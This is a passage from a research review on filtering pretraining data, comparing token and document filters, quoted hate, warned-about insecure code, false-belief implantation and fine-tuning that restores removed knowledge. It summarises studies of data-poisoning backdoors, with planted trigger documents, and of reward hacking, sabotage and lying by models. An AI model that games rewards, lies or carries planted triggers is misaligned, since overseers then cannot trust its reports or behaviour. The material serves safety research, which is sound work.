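Flipping 10% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. As the error rate rose, the compute slowdown shrank quickly at first and then leveled off, so a small loss of accuracy did the most damage to a good classifier. This is probably because the slowdown depends on how much medical text gets through the filter. If the share of medical tokens that get through rises from 1% to 2%, the model sees twice as much medical text, whereas a rise from 30% to 31% makes almost no difference.

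But real classifiers' mistakes are not random. A classifier that always misses one branch of medicine would leave that branch intact and suppress the rest, and an average error rate would not show this.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold. In the second test, the researchers used loss masking and let the filter remove increasing shares of the corpus. An aggressive filter catches nearly all the medical text along with a lot of harmless text. A sufficiently large model can still learn the harmless subjects from the harmless text that remains. With enough scale, removing more gave a better combination of high medical loss and low loss elsewhere. At any given size, though, the more heavily filtered models were worse at everything.

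The third test is the most encouraging for filtering dangerous subjects by token. Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or whole documents, and gave each token the label of the text it came from. With document labels, every "the" in a medical article counts as medical. Classifiers trained on these labels were still only slightly worse at predicting the autoencoder's labels. The filters built from them were only marginally less effective, though the gap widened as the models grew.

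This probably works because the wrong labels cancel out. A sentence about the weather in a medical article is labeled medical, but similar sentences appear in many other documents labeled harmless, so the classifier learns that weather is not medical. O'Brien and colleagues used a specialists' collection of sensitive biology papers that has only document labels. This result suggests that such a collection could be used to train a token filter. The canceling would work less well for a passage like the one in Page A if all its words were ordinary, because their harmless uses would outnumber the dangerous use.

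In the last test, a small model with only 13 million parameters learned from part of the correctly labeled data and then labeled the rest. The 224-million-parameter classifier trained only on the small model's labels. It became better than the small model at classifying tokens, so it had learned to ignore some of the small model's mistakes, but it was consistently worse at classifying documents. The number of examples may explain the difference, since the same texts contain millions of tokens but only 128,000 documents, and errors average out better over more examples.

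These tests don't resolve a larger problem, which is that the original labels came from models far more capable than the ones Rathi and Radford were training. As they point out, such a gap becomes harder to find as models grow, and a developer training one of the most capable models may have no better model to supply labels.

### Where the token method would lose its advantage

Rathi and Radford's results do not show how poor token labels must be before document filtering becomes the better choice, because they flipped token labels without degrading a document filter to match. They also compared the classifiers they had built along the way, each set to flag exactly 20% of tokens. The more accurate classifiers generally made better filters, but even the weakest had an F1 of about 0.8.

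The example documents suggest that the recall a token filter needs to leave less harmful text behind than a document filter depends on the mix of documents in the corpus. In the earlier corpus of ten pages like Page A and one harmful manual, a document filter that dropped only the manual caught 77% of the harmful tokens, so a token filter needs recall above 77% to do better. If the corpus has one page like Page A for each manual, the document filter catches 97%, and the token filter needs recall above 97%.

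An F1 of 0.894 could correspond to any recall of 81% or more. The medical classifier would therefore have higher recall than the document filter in the first corpus, but might have lower recall in the second. Even there, it would discard much less harmless text than a document filter that also tried to catch the mixed pages. How accurate a token classifier needs to be thus depends on how much of the harmful text is in documents devoted to it. For medicine, a large part of the corpus was slightly medical, which favors the token method. Nobody has published a comparable count for weapons-related text.

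## What a model learns from harmful text quoted in order to criticize it

A classifier that finds every hateful sentence in Essay B but doesn't recognize that the historian is quoting will treat the essay like the pamphlet itself. Whether that is a mistake depends on what a model trained on the essay would learn. If it would learn the same thing from the essay as from the pamphlet alone, a developer has little reason to exempt the essay from filtering. The evidence about classifiers is much better than the evidence about what models learn.

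### Can a classifier recognize a quotation?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short sentences for testing hate-speech classifiers, sorted into 29 tests of one skill each. They first interviewed 21 staff members of organizations that work against online hate. Several complained that moderation systems flag people who quote abusers to call them out. Two of the tests therefore consist of denouncements. In one, the speaker quotes a hateful remark and calls it hurtful. In the other, the speaker tells someone to stop making such remarks.

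The researchers tested four classifiers, two built on BERT (a small open language model) and two commercial products. The table compares their accuracy on denouncements with their accuracy on plain statements that some group of people are scum or pests.

| Classifier | Plain dehumanizing statements | Denouncements that quote hate | Denouncements that refer to hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First BERT model | 91.4% | 26.6% | 29.1% |
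| Second BERT model | 80.7% | 32.9% | 29.8% |
| Perspective | 98.6% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| SiftNinja | 10.0% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

Perspective caught nearly all the hate, but it also flagged about five out of six sentences that quoted hate to object to it. SiftNinja did well on denouncements only because it flagged very little of anything. Both results fit classifiers that respond to words and ignore the speaker's purpose. The classifiers date from 2020, though, and the test sentences average nine words, while Essay B gives a classifier 850 tokens of evidence about the historian's purpose.

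*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on more natural text, using pairs made up of a hateful or false claim and a reply to it. Perspective's toxicity score flagged 20% of the replies to hate and missed 37% of the hate. GPT-4 flagged 8.9% of those replies and missed 20% of the hate. On misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 10.2% of the replies and missed 8% of the false claims.

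GPT-4 did worse when the researchers asked it directly whether a text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. It mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It flagged 15.8% of the replies it got wrong on this question as harmful, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 raises these false alarms because it fails to recognize the quotation. That is plausible, but some texts may be hard enough to cause both errors.

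GPT-4 flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jewish people and 1% of those that defended women. It often flagged replies that mentioned vaccines or mRNA, and seldom flagged replies that used strong words such as "fake" or "lying". A historian who rebuts a pamphlet in measured prose is therefore more likely to be flagged than an angry one. GPT-4 also flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and 10% of those that did not. For replies to hate the figures were 29% and 7%, but the percentages imply that only seven of those replies had quotation marks. The researchers' explanation is that people quote word for word when the language is especially severe, as in Essay B. On average, the replies shared a run of between three and four words with the text they answered, whereas the historian quotes 150 tokens.

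When Gligorić and colleagues gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, a few examples, and an instruction to reason in steps before answering, its false alarms fell from 8.9% to 1.6% on hate and from 10.2% to 4.2% on misinformation. The share of real hate and misinformation it caught fell by only two or three percentage points.

### Discussing harm and promoting it

A large model can also label training examples for a smaller classifier. *Towards Safer Pretraining* describes a classifier trained this way. For each of five kinds of harm, it labels a page Safe if the page is unrelated to the harm, Topical if it reports, discusses or criticizes the harm, and Toxic if it promotes it. Essay B would be Topical and the pamphlet Toxic.

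The Microsoft researchers who developed this scheme first wrote a prompt for GPT-4o and compared its answers with the judgments of two experts on 491 web pages. On the Toxic label, the prompt had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79. Perspective, which scored each page in 500-character chunks and kept the highest score, had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.51. They then used the prompt to label web pages and trained several small models on 253,000 of them. The best model accepted up to 1,024 tokens of a page and had an F1 of 0.85 on the Toxic label, compared with 0.83 for the same kind of model limited to 512 tokens.

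A two-point gain from doubling the window is modest. The gain may be larger on long pages, since pages that already fit don't benefit and so lower the average. Essay B would just fit into 1,024 tokens, and Page A would lose its second half.

The scores also measure agreement with GPT-4o's labels, so the small model may have learned GPT-4o's mistakes. The overall score obscures the small model's weaker performance on hate and violence, where its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44, compared with an F1 of 0.91 for sexual content. Most of its false positives were pages that only report harm. The classifier therefore performs worst on the kind of harm and the kind of page that Essay B represents.

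These errors matter more because such pages are common. By GPT-4o's labels, 3.5% of the pages in FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, discuss hate or violence and 0.3% promote it. In C4 the shares are 2.8% and 0.3%. In 1,000 FineWeb pages, a filter with the error rates GPT-4 had before Gligorić and colleagues taught it the distinction would flag about three of the discussions and two or three of the hateful pages, so more than half of what it removed would be pages like Essay B. With the error rates after teaching, the share would be about a fifth. These figures are rough because web pages are not short replies, but they show why a false-alarm rate of 9% on quotations is high.

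### What the training signal contains

If the filter lets the historian's essay through, what the model learns from it depends partly on where the criticism appears, because a model predicts each token only from earlier ones. If the historian writes "The author then makes a false accusation" and then quotes the pamphlet, the model learns to predict the pamphlet's words after a sentence like that. If the historian quotes first and objects afterwards, the model predicts the quoted words without the objection in its context. The training signal from the 150 quoted tokens is then the same as if the passage had appeared, after the same opening, in a page that endorsed it.

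The rebuttal that follows a harmful quotation trains the model to recognize the claims being rebutted, but it does not cancel what the model learns from the quoted words.

### Code wrapped in warnings

In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested how much protection an explicit warning gives. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on several mixtures of clean code and insecure code, such as database queries that an attacker can hijack, and treated the insecure code differently in each mixture. The fine-tuned models then wrote code for tasks where such flaws often occur.

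| Added training text | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code wrapped in warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Passing references in fiction or news | 23.3% | 0% |
| Extra secure code | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that a warning such as "DO NOT USE" gives essentially no protection, and that developers should treat every negative example as a positive one. Enkhbayar's statistical argument is that the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is not significant.

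That argument is weak, because the experiment was probably very small. The main text gives no sample size, but every figure in the middle column matches a whole number out of 30 (5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3). If there were 30 outputs per model, the warnings reduced the number of insecure outputs by two, from 25 to 23. The 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 13 percentage points more insecure code to about 27 points less. To detect a seven-point gap reliably, Enkhbayar would have needed around 560 outputs per model. The data are compatible with a warning that does nothing and with one that prevents a third of the insecure code. They rule out a warning that works well, since 23 out of 30 is far above the untouched model's 5 out of 30. The rise from 5 to 10 after prose descriptions could easily be chance.

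Every output of the model trained on warnings repeated the warning. Enkhbayar takes this as a sign of rigid pattern completion. The repetition does show that the model learned the warning along with the code, as a model trained to predict the next token should. If someone asks for a database query, insecure code under the heading "DO NOT USE" is a bad answer, but it is less dangerous than the same code with no heading.

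It is less clear what the model learned about the warning. It put one in every output, including the quarter or so with no insecure code, so it was not using the warning to distinguish insecure code from other code. Perhaps it had learned little more than a page layout. A better test would block the warning text during generation and check whether the insecure code disappears too. The control tokens of Korbak and colleagues work on that principle, but every sentence in their corpus carried one of two marks, so their model had seen examples of text not marked "bad".

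Enkhbayar also examined a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, with a sparse autoencoder. A feature associated with code execution was about equally active when the model wrote insecure code with and without warnings, and at least seven times weaker when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar infers that the model does not distinguish describing a flaw from committing it. But the outputs with and without warnings contain the same kind of insecure code, so a feature that responds to such code ought to be active in both. Supporting the inference would require looking for features that distinguish the two and finding none.

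### Documents for and against a behavior

In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, by contrast, the outcome clearly depended on whether the training documents described a model as cheating. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by violating the intent of a request. They had a language model write two large sets of documents. One set describes Anthropic's model Claude as always cheating in this way when it can, and the other describes it as never doing so. Neither set includes an example of the cheating, and both use words related to reward hacking about equally often.

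The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one of two sets of documents, the first saying that Claude cheats and the second saying that it doesn't. They then gave the models tasks that tempt a model to cheat. In the largest model, the first set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a smaller model, the rate rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. But one mid-sized model did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second.

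After training on the documents against cheating, the largest model cheated less but reasoned more often in its private notes about maximizing its reward. The rate rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% after the documents in favor of cheating. Hu and colleagues think the rate rose because some of the documents against cheating argue that following the user's wishes is the best way to get reward, and so discuss reward at length. Essay B might similarly leave a model less inclined to the pamphlet's views but more familiar with its themes.

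Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary, and they used very large amounts of text. The training sets contained 92 million and 150 million tokens, and the models trained on them three times at the end of pretraining. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the effect. One critical essay among trillions of tokens would have no measurable effect, although a whole genre of such essays might.

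The two results are compatible. Enkhbayar's model was trained on the insecure code itself and learned to predict it token by token, regardless of the surrounding text. The documents at Anthropic contained no cheating to copy, so the models could learn only from the claims about Claude, which were opposite in the two sets. On this reading, criticism affects what a model learns from a description but has much less effect on whether it can reproduce text it was trained on.

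Condemnation does not always help, either. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that Anthropic found this effect, then tried training prompts that explicitly allow reward hacking. Forbidding a behavior while a model practices it differs from quoting it in an essay, but the finding is a reason not to assume that criticizing harmful text protects a model from learning the harm.

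### False claims and their corrections

Pamphlets also make factual claims, and a model might come to believe them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on invented documents that supported one false claim, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Belief began to appear after one to five million tokens. The model often kept the belief even when an instruction warned that it had been trained on something false, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

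Slocum and colleagues also attributed the claim to famous people and institutions in some versions of the documents, to invented ones in others, and to nobody in the rest. The model believed the claim equally firmly in each case. If a model ignores the standing of the source, it might ignore a historian's disapproval too. But they also found that documents implanted a claim much better when they were consistent with it and reinforced it directly. A rebuttal does neither, so it would probably implant the claim less well. The study aimed to implant beliefs and was not designed to test rebuttals.

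Older experiments suggest that models can learn to discount a source. *Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment in which two invented news outlets described the same chatbots differently, and the training data also contained examples of the chatbots' real behavior. The models learned to give the answer of whichever outlet matched the examples more often. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports a similar effect with two tags, one of which had reliably introduced true statements. The models later treated new statements behind that tag as true to a greater extent. In both cases the training data showed which source to trust, but Slocum and colleagues' documents gave the model no such evidence. The web may provide some, because claims that follow words like "the myth that" disagree with most other pages, but that is a guess.

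The closest test on real text used Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019 and 2020, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, repeating the training three times for each. They asked each trained model 12 questions about the fires, none of which contained the false claim.

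Models trained on the misleading posts stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 for models trained on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for those trained on neutral text. The difference between 3 and 1 is too small to be meaningful, so the corrected posts had about the same effect as neutral text. Rebuttals usually repeat the falsehood, though, and corrected posts need not, so this result is encouraging for Essay B but not conclusive.

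The models trained on the misleading posts tended to retain the story but not the inflated number. When the researchers varied the number and the wording separately, posts that mentioned arrests led models to make the arson claim even if the posts gave the correct figure of 24. A filter that masked only the false figure would have missed most of the problem.

Tian and Rizoiu also show that asking a model directly is a poor way to find out what it has absorbed. They trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and compared a direct question with a game in which the model answers yes-or-no questions about groups of cities and a fixed rule picks a capital from its answers. Across eight models, the false capital beat the true one on the direct question 96% to 100% of the time, but the game produced the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after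 truthful training. The direct question also missed some effects of the false training. When the smallest model received a smaller dose, the true capital still won the direct question in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice turned into the false one. A developer who checks whether a model believes the pamphlet by asking it may therefore be falsely reassured.

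### Four ways to treat Essay B

Suppose that 350 of the historian's 850 tokens introduce the pamphlet and restate its arguments in the historian's own words, and that the other 500 rebut it. A developer then has at least four choices.

| Treatment | Tokens the model learns to predict | What it loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the essay | 0 | the history and the rebuttal | nothing from this essay |
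| Keep the essay | 1,000 | nothing | the model can write the pamphlet's sentences without the criticism |
| Mask the quotation | 850 | practice in quoting the pamphlet | the model learns the claims from the historian's restatement |
| Mask everything but the criticism | 500 | also the background and the account of what the pamphlet argued | very little |

If the whole essay is dropped, the model gets no practice answering such claims. Dropping it also seems unnecessary, because masking only the quotation works about as well to keep the model from writing like the pamphleteer.

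The harm from keeping such quotations in training data is easy to exaggerate. A model should be able to quote a hateful pamphlet when a history student asks for the wording. The worry is that it will write such sentences unasked, but the evidence for that comes mostly from text with no criticism around it, such as the 4chan posts that Li and colleagues used. Enkhbayar's result suggests that criticism won't prevent it. However, his models learned from code that had a warning label and no discussion, and they always reproduced the label with the code.

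Masking the quotation keeps the rebuttal intelligible and is a reasonable compromise for hateful language. It would leave the historian's paraphrases in the loss, though, and the bushfire experiment suggests that a model can still learn a story from the way a text is worded. The risk seems small for a careful paraphrase such as "the author blamed the town's immigrants for the fire", since the sentence attributes the claim to someone else.

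Masking everything but the criticism would keep the model from learning to produce the paraphrases. But the model would learn to condemn the pamphlet without learning to explain its argument neutrally, which students also need. The masking would also require a classifier that can tell quotation, paraphrase and rebuttal apart sentence by sentence, and Microsoft's classifier has a precision of 0.59 even on whole pages about hate.

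None of these experiments trained matching models on the same hateful quotations with and without a rebuttal, so the evidence for keeping or masking Essay B is indirect.

### Quoted instructions and quoted opinions

The case would be different if the historian had quoted instructions. A hateful opinion does harm when someone asserts it and others come to share it, so it matters a great deal whether the writer endorses it. Working instructions for making a weapon are equally harmful in a terrorist's manual, a court judgment or an essay deploring terrorism, because a reader needs only the steps and a model can learn them from any of the three.

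Sorting pages by intent therefore suits opinions much better than instructions. The Microsoft scheme counts tutorials in ethical hacking as Topical, and so worth keeping, but they teach techniques that a criminal could use. For technical knowledge, filtering should depend only on the content, whatever the writer's attitude, as it does with the blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues.

Enkhbayar's insecure code falls between the two. Any programming textbook describes it, so the danger is that a model will write it out of habit for someone who wanted safe code. False factual claims are also in between, because they harm only people who believe them, but their wording can make a story persist after it has been corrected.

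A developer could run two classifiers, one that flags dangerous content regardless of how the document frames it, and one that flags hateful or false assertions but ignores quotations. Suppose 30 of the 150 tokens in the historian's quotation explain how to build a firebomb. The first classifier would flag those 30, and the second would leave the other 120 alone. Removing the 30 is probably better than masking them, because the historian's argument about the pamphlet's hatred is unlikely to depend on them.

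## When acting on tokens changes a model's behavior more than dropping documents

A document filter will leave many short harmful passages in the corpus, either because it misses them or because the developer chose to keep the documents that contain them. How much this matters depends on how much a model can learn from a few harmful tokens scattered through harmless text.

### How little text can teach

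An early, accidental example comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, could translate French. The researchers expected little because they had removed non-English pages from the model's 40 gigabytes of web text. They showed it a few pairs of French and English sentences and then gave it a new sentence to translate. It scored 11.5 for French to English on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely a translation matches a human one. This was well below the 33.5 of the best system of the time that had learned without paired translations, but it beat several earlier systems of that kind.

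A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the corpus, or 0.025% of it. Some French survived inside English pages, as when a speaker quotes a French saying and adds a translation. The detector may have missed phrases that short, so the true amount could be larger. The model scored only 5 when translating from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a learned dictionary. Radford and colleagues credit its better score from French into English to its strong English. This small amount of French therefore gave the model a rough ability to read the language but very little ability to write it.

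These fragments were unusually instructive because many included a translation. Technical instructions with an explanation beside them would be instructive in the same way.

Influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for more or less, provide similar evidence. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies them to language models, and one of its analyses treats single tokens as the examples. According to Rathi and Radford's summary, influence can vary substantially among tokens in the same document. A score for the whole document hides that variation, though a classifier trained to recognize a subject may also miss some of the influential tokens.

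In a poisoning attack, someone plants text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data. Each planted document began with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

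At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant the behavior, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. In a separate experiment with a different trigger, further training on clean text did weaken the planted behavior, though slowly.

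*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a case in which adding clean examples made poisoned ones more effective. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the model's best rate of German answers stayed between 42% and 62% however many clean examples they added, up to 400,000. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced the behavior at most 4% of the time. With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean ones eventually lowered the rate, so dilution works when the number of poisoned examples is small enough.

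These results suggest that developers should worry about the number of harmful passages a filter misses, not only their share of the corpus. If one page in 100,000 resembled Page A and the document filter missed them all, the 410-million-document corpus of O'Brien and colleagues would still contain 4,100 such pages, with 246,000 harmful tokens in total. A corpus ten times larger would contain 41,000 such pages and about 2.5 million harmful tokens, although their share would be the same. Developers use larger corpora to train larger models, which also tend to learn more from each example.

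Souly and colleagues taught their models one association by repeating it 250 times, so 250 is not a threshold for dangerous knowledge. A set of 4,100 hobby pages might contain 4,100 unrelated facts, and a model would need many of them, in the right combination, before it could do anything dangerous. Harmful passages on the web would also usually lack a rare trigger phrase that makes them easy to learn. Someone could plant such passages deliberately, however, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that comments planted on web pages did not seem to change how a filtering pipeline rated the pages' quality.

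A fixed number of documents can affect a model of any size, even though Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. Their measure, compute slowdown, is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model can therefore fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more medicine than a smaller filtered model. Safety ultimately depends on the absolute level of knowledge.

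### Undoing the filter by fine-tuning

The loss and exam results described earlier measure a filtered model's knowledge before anyone trains it further. Rathi and Radford also measured how much further training it takes to restore the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they chose the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the parameters) that reached this point in the fewest steps.

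The comparison was an unfiltered model treated with representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles a finished model's processing of medical text. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU did, loss masking 3 times as many and token removal 13 times as many.

Token removal was therefore nearly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, and loss masking twice as hard. These gaps are much smaller than the gap in compute slowdown. The relearning test is closer to what an attacker would do, so it is probably the better guide to how much protection the token methods add. A ninefold increase in the fine-tuning needed helps little if document filtering takes little fine-tuning to undo. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to their pretraining compute, and the protection from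 RMU shrank fastest.

Document filtering looks weaker in Rathi and Radford's experiments than in those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose document-filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining. Rathi and Radford's resisted 1.5 times as much. The experiments differ in subject, model size and test of recovery, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. One plausible cause is that medicine is scattered across many documents that a document filter keeps, so the model would begin the attack with much of its medical knowledge intact.

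### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may also want a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject instead of inventing answers. A model would seem likely to refuse more accurately if it knew the subject, and the work on toxic text described earlier supports that. Rathi and Radford tested whether this holds for medicine.

They trained each of their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer everyday requests from Alpaca, a public collection, normally. Then they tested the models on new questions of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge which answers were refusals. They repeated the training three times with different random seeds.

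| Pretraining | New health questions | New everyday requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | refused some | answered |
| Document filtering | refused many | refused almost as often |
| Loss masking | refused slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | answered |
| Token removal | refused twice as many as the unfiltered model | answered |

The model with document filtering learned to refuse, but it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which would make it nearly useless to a user. The results were similar when the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence.

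Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model with token removal can refuse medical questions without understanding medicine, because it only has to distinguish tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not. A question about a catheter is full of unfamiliar tokens, which are a good signal to refuse. This would also explain why their result does not contradict the toxicity research, since the words in an insult are familiar even to a model trained on clean text.

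The same reasoning may explain the poor result for document filtering, though the researchers do not test this. Many of the pages a document filter keeps still contain medical words, so a health question would be only partly unfamiliar to the model. That would make it harder for the model to distinguish the question from an everyday request.

To check their explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. But they had trouble telling neurology papers from infectious disease papers, as one would expect if all medical text were equally unfamiliar to them.

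This seriously limits a developer who wants fine control. If the developer removes both ordinary and dangerous virology, the model may not be able to tell them apart when it is later trained to answer questions about flu and refuse questions about weapons. It can learn to refuse everything it does not know, but that is acceptable only if the filter removed nothing the model should discuss. An imprecise filter can therefore lead the model to refuse harmless questions, as well as removing useful knowledge.

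### Why visible context weakens a mask

Loss masking did worse than removal in both tests. Neither method trains the model to predict the harmful tokens, but masking leaves them in the input, where the model can learn to use them to predict later tokens. Wang and colleagues rely on this effect to teach models to recognize toxic text, but it can also teach a model knowledge that a developer is trying to remove.

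Suppose an article explains that a patient was taking warfarin, a blood thinner, so the surgeon expected heavy bleeding. If the classifier flags "warfarin" but misses "bleeding", masking trains the model to predict "bleeding" with "warfarin" visible earlier in the passage, so the model learns to connect the drug with its effect. Under token removal, the model sees a placeholder instead of the drug's name and learns only that surgeons sometimes expect bleeding. Missed tokens therefore do more harm under masking, because the model can learn from them about the flagged tokens that came before.

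Later fine-tuning of the masked model can build on those connections. The model already has some internal representation of medical words and mainly needs to learn to produce them. A model trained with token removal also has to learn what the words mean, which fits the fourfold difference between the two in the fine-tuning test. This explanation also fits the refusal results, since medical words would be familiar to a model that had read them throughout pretraining.

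Removal had no such advantage for the private values that Tyagi and colleagues tested, because the surrounding text did not depend on them. For Page A, removal is safer if the hobbyist returns to the dangerous technique later in the article. Otherwise, the two methods should do about equally well.

### Missed labels and selective gradient masking

Every method so far depends on finding the harmful text, and the model trains on any passage they miss as it would on any other text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to limit the damage from missed passages with selective gradient masking, which controls where in the model the knowledge ends up. The training algorithm uses the gradient to adjust each parameter to lower the loss, and masking the gradient leaves some parameters unchanged.

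The developer reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. In the largest experiment, which targeted biology, the reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 other hidden units in each layer. The developer also sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

| Text | Parameters the model uses to predict it | Parameters it changes |
|---|---|---|
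| Labeled as biology | all | only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as not biology | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which should remove the model's knowledge of biology. Training on the text labeled as not biology prepares the model to work without those parameters.

The method is useful because biology text that nobody labeled also mostly changes the reserved parameters. Once these parameters have begun to specialize in biology, they respond strongly to any biology passage, so training on it leaves the other parameters nearly unchanged. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *Gradient Routing*, which introduced the general approach.

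In a small demonstration on single tokens, Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model and, wherever the next word was "California", let learning affect only one dimension of the model's internal activity in most of its layers. That dimension became associated with "California", but also with the related words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not treated specially. Shilov and colleagues later checked for this effect in the gradients and found that unlabeled text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved parameters, although the difference was much less clear for the rest of the model.

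To measure the effect of missed labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. When they left 20% of the Spanish stories unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens as if they were harmless. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, which they call leakage, is about 0.007. Under document filtering it would be 1, because every missed token has its full effect.

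Leakage in that model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Data filtering may instead have to become more accurate as models grow, because the poisoning results suggest that it takes about the same number of bad examples to affect a large model as a small one.

Spanish and English are among the easiest kinds of text to separate, so the second experiment is a better guide to mixed documents. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. A classifier gave each article one topic, so the labels missed a good deal of biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. These articles resemble Page A much more than Spanish stories do.

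One study compared selective gradient masking with two document filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At the end of training, the model trained with masking had a higher loss on biology than either filtered model, and its loss on the neighboring subjects was between theirs. It had kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry that the strict filter removed, while learning less biology than the weak filter allowed.

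Unfamiliar vocabulary should distort these losses less than it distorts ordinary text loss, because the researchers let each model adjust its overall probability for each token before they measured the losses. They did not make this adjustment when they measured leakage.

Selective gradient masking left the model with slightly higher loss on general subjects than an unfiltered model. The researchers equate this to wasting 5% of the training compute in one part of the paper and 6% in another. Fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text restored the model's biology knowledge in 350 steps, compared with 350 for the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter and 50 for RMU. Selective gradient masking therefore copes better with bad labels than document filtering does, but is about as hard to undo.

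Shilov and colleagues did not compare their method with token filtering, which would handle the biology in a medical article more directly. The two methods could be combined. Cloud and colleagues chose token by token which parameters to update, so a developer with a token classifier could send the 60 tokens of Page A to the reserved parameters and rely on absorption for the passages the classifier missed. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large corpus. The experiments are also far below commercial scale, and they measure loss on harmless stand-ins without testing what the models can do.

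A company could also use the method to get two models from one training run. It could offer the original, which knows the subject, to vetted biosecurity researchers and the version with that knowledge deleted to everyone else. Rathi and Radford suggest a similar arrangement for filtered models, in which the developer teaches the missing subject back to a private copy. Neither arrangement protects against dangerous text that a user supplies in the prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is.

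### Dispositions

The results so far are about knowledge, which a developer can at least describe as a topic. A disposition, such as a willingness to deceive, is harder to locate in text, and the main experiment on filtering for one used whole documents.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models misbehave partly because so much writing portrays AI as dangerous. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each and changed only the text about AI. For one model, they used a blocklist to find general discussion of AI and unfavorable mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They dropped every flagged document whole, 9.3% of the main corpus, and replaced them with repeats of documents that had passed.

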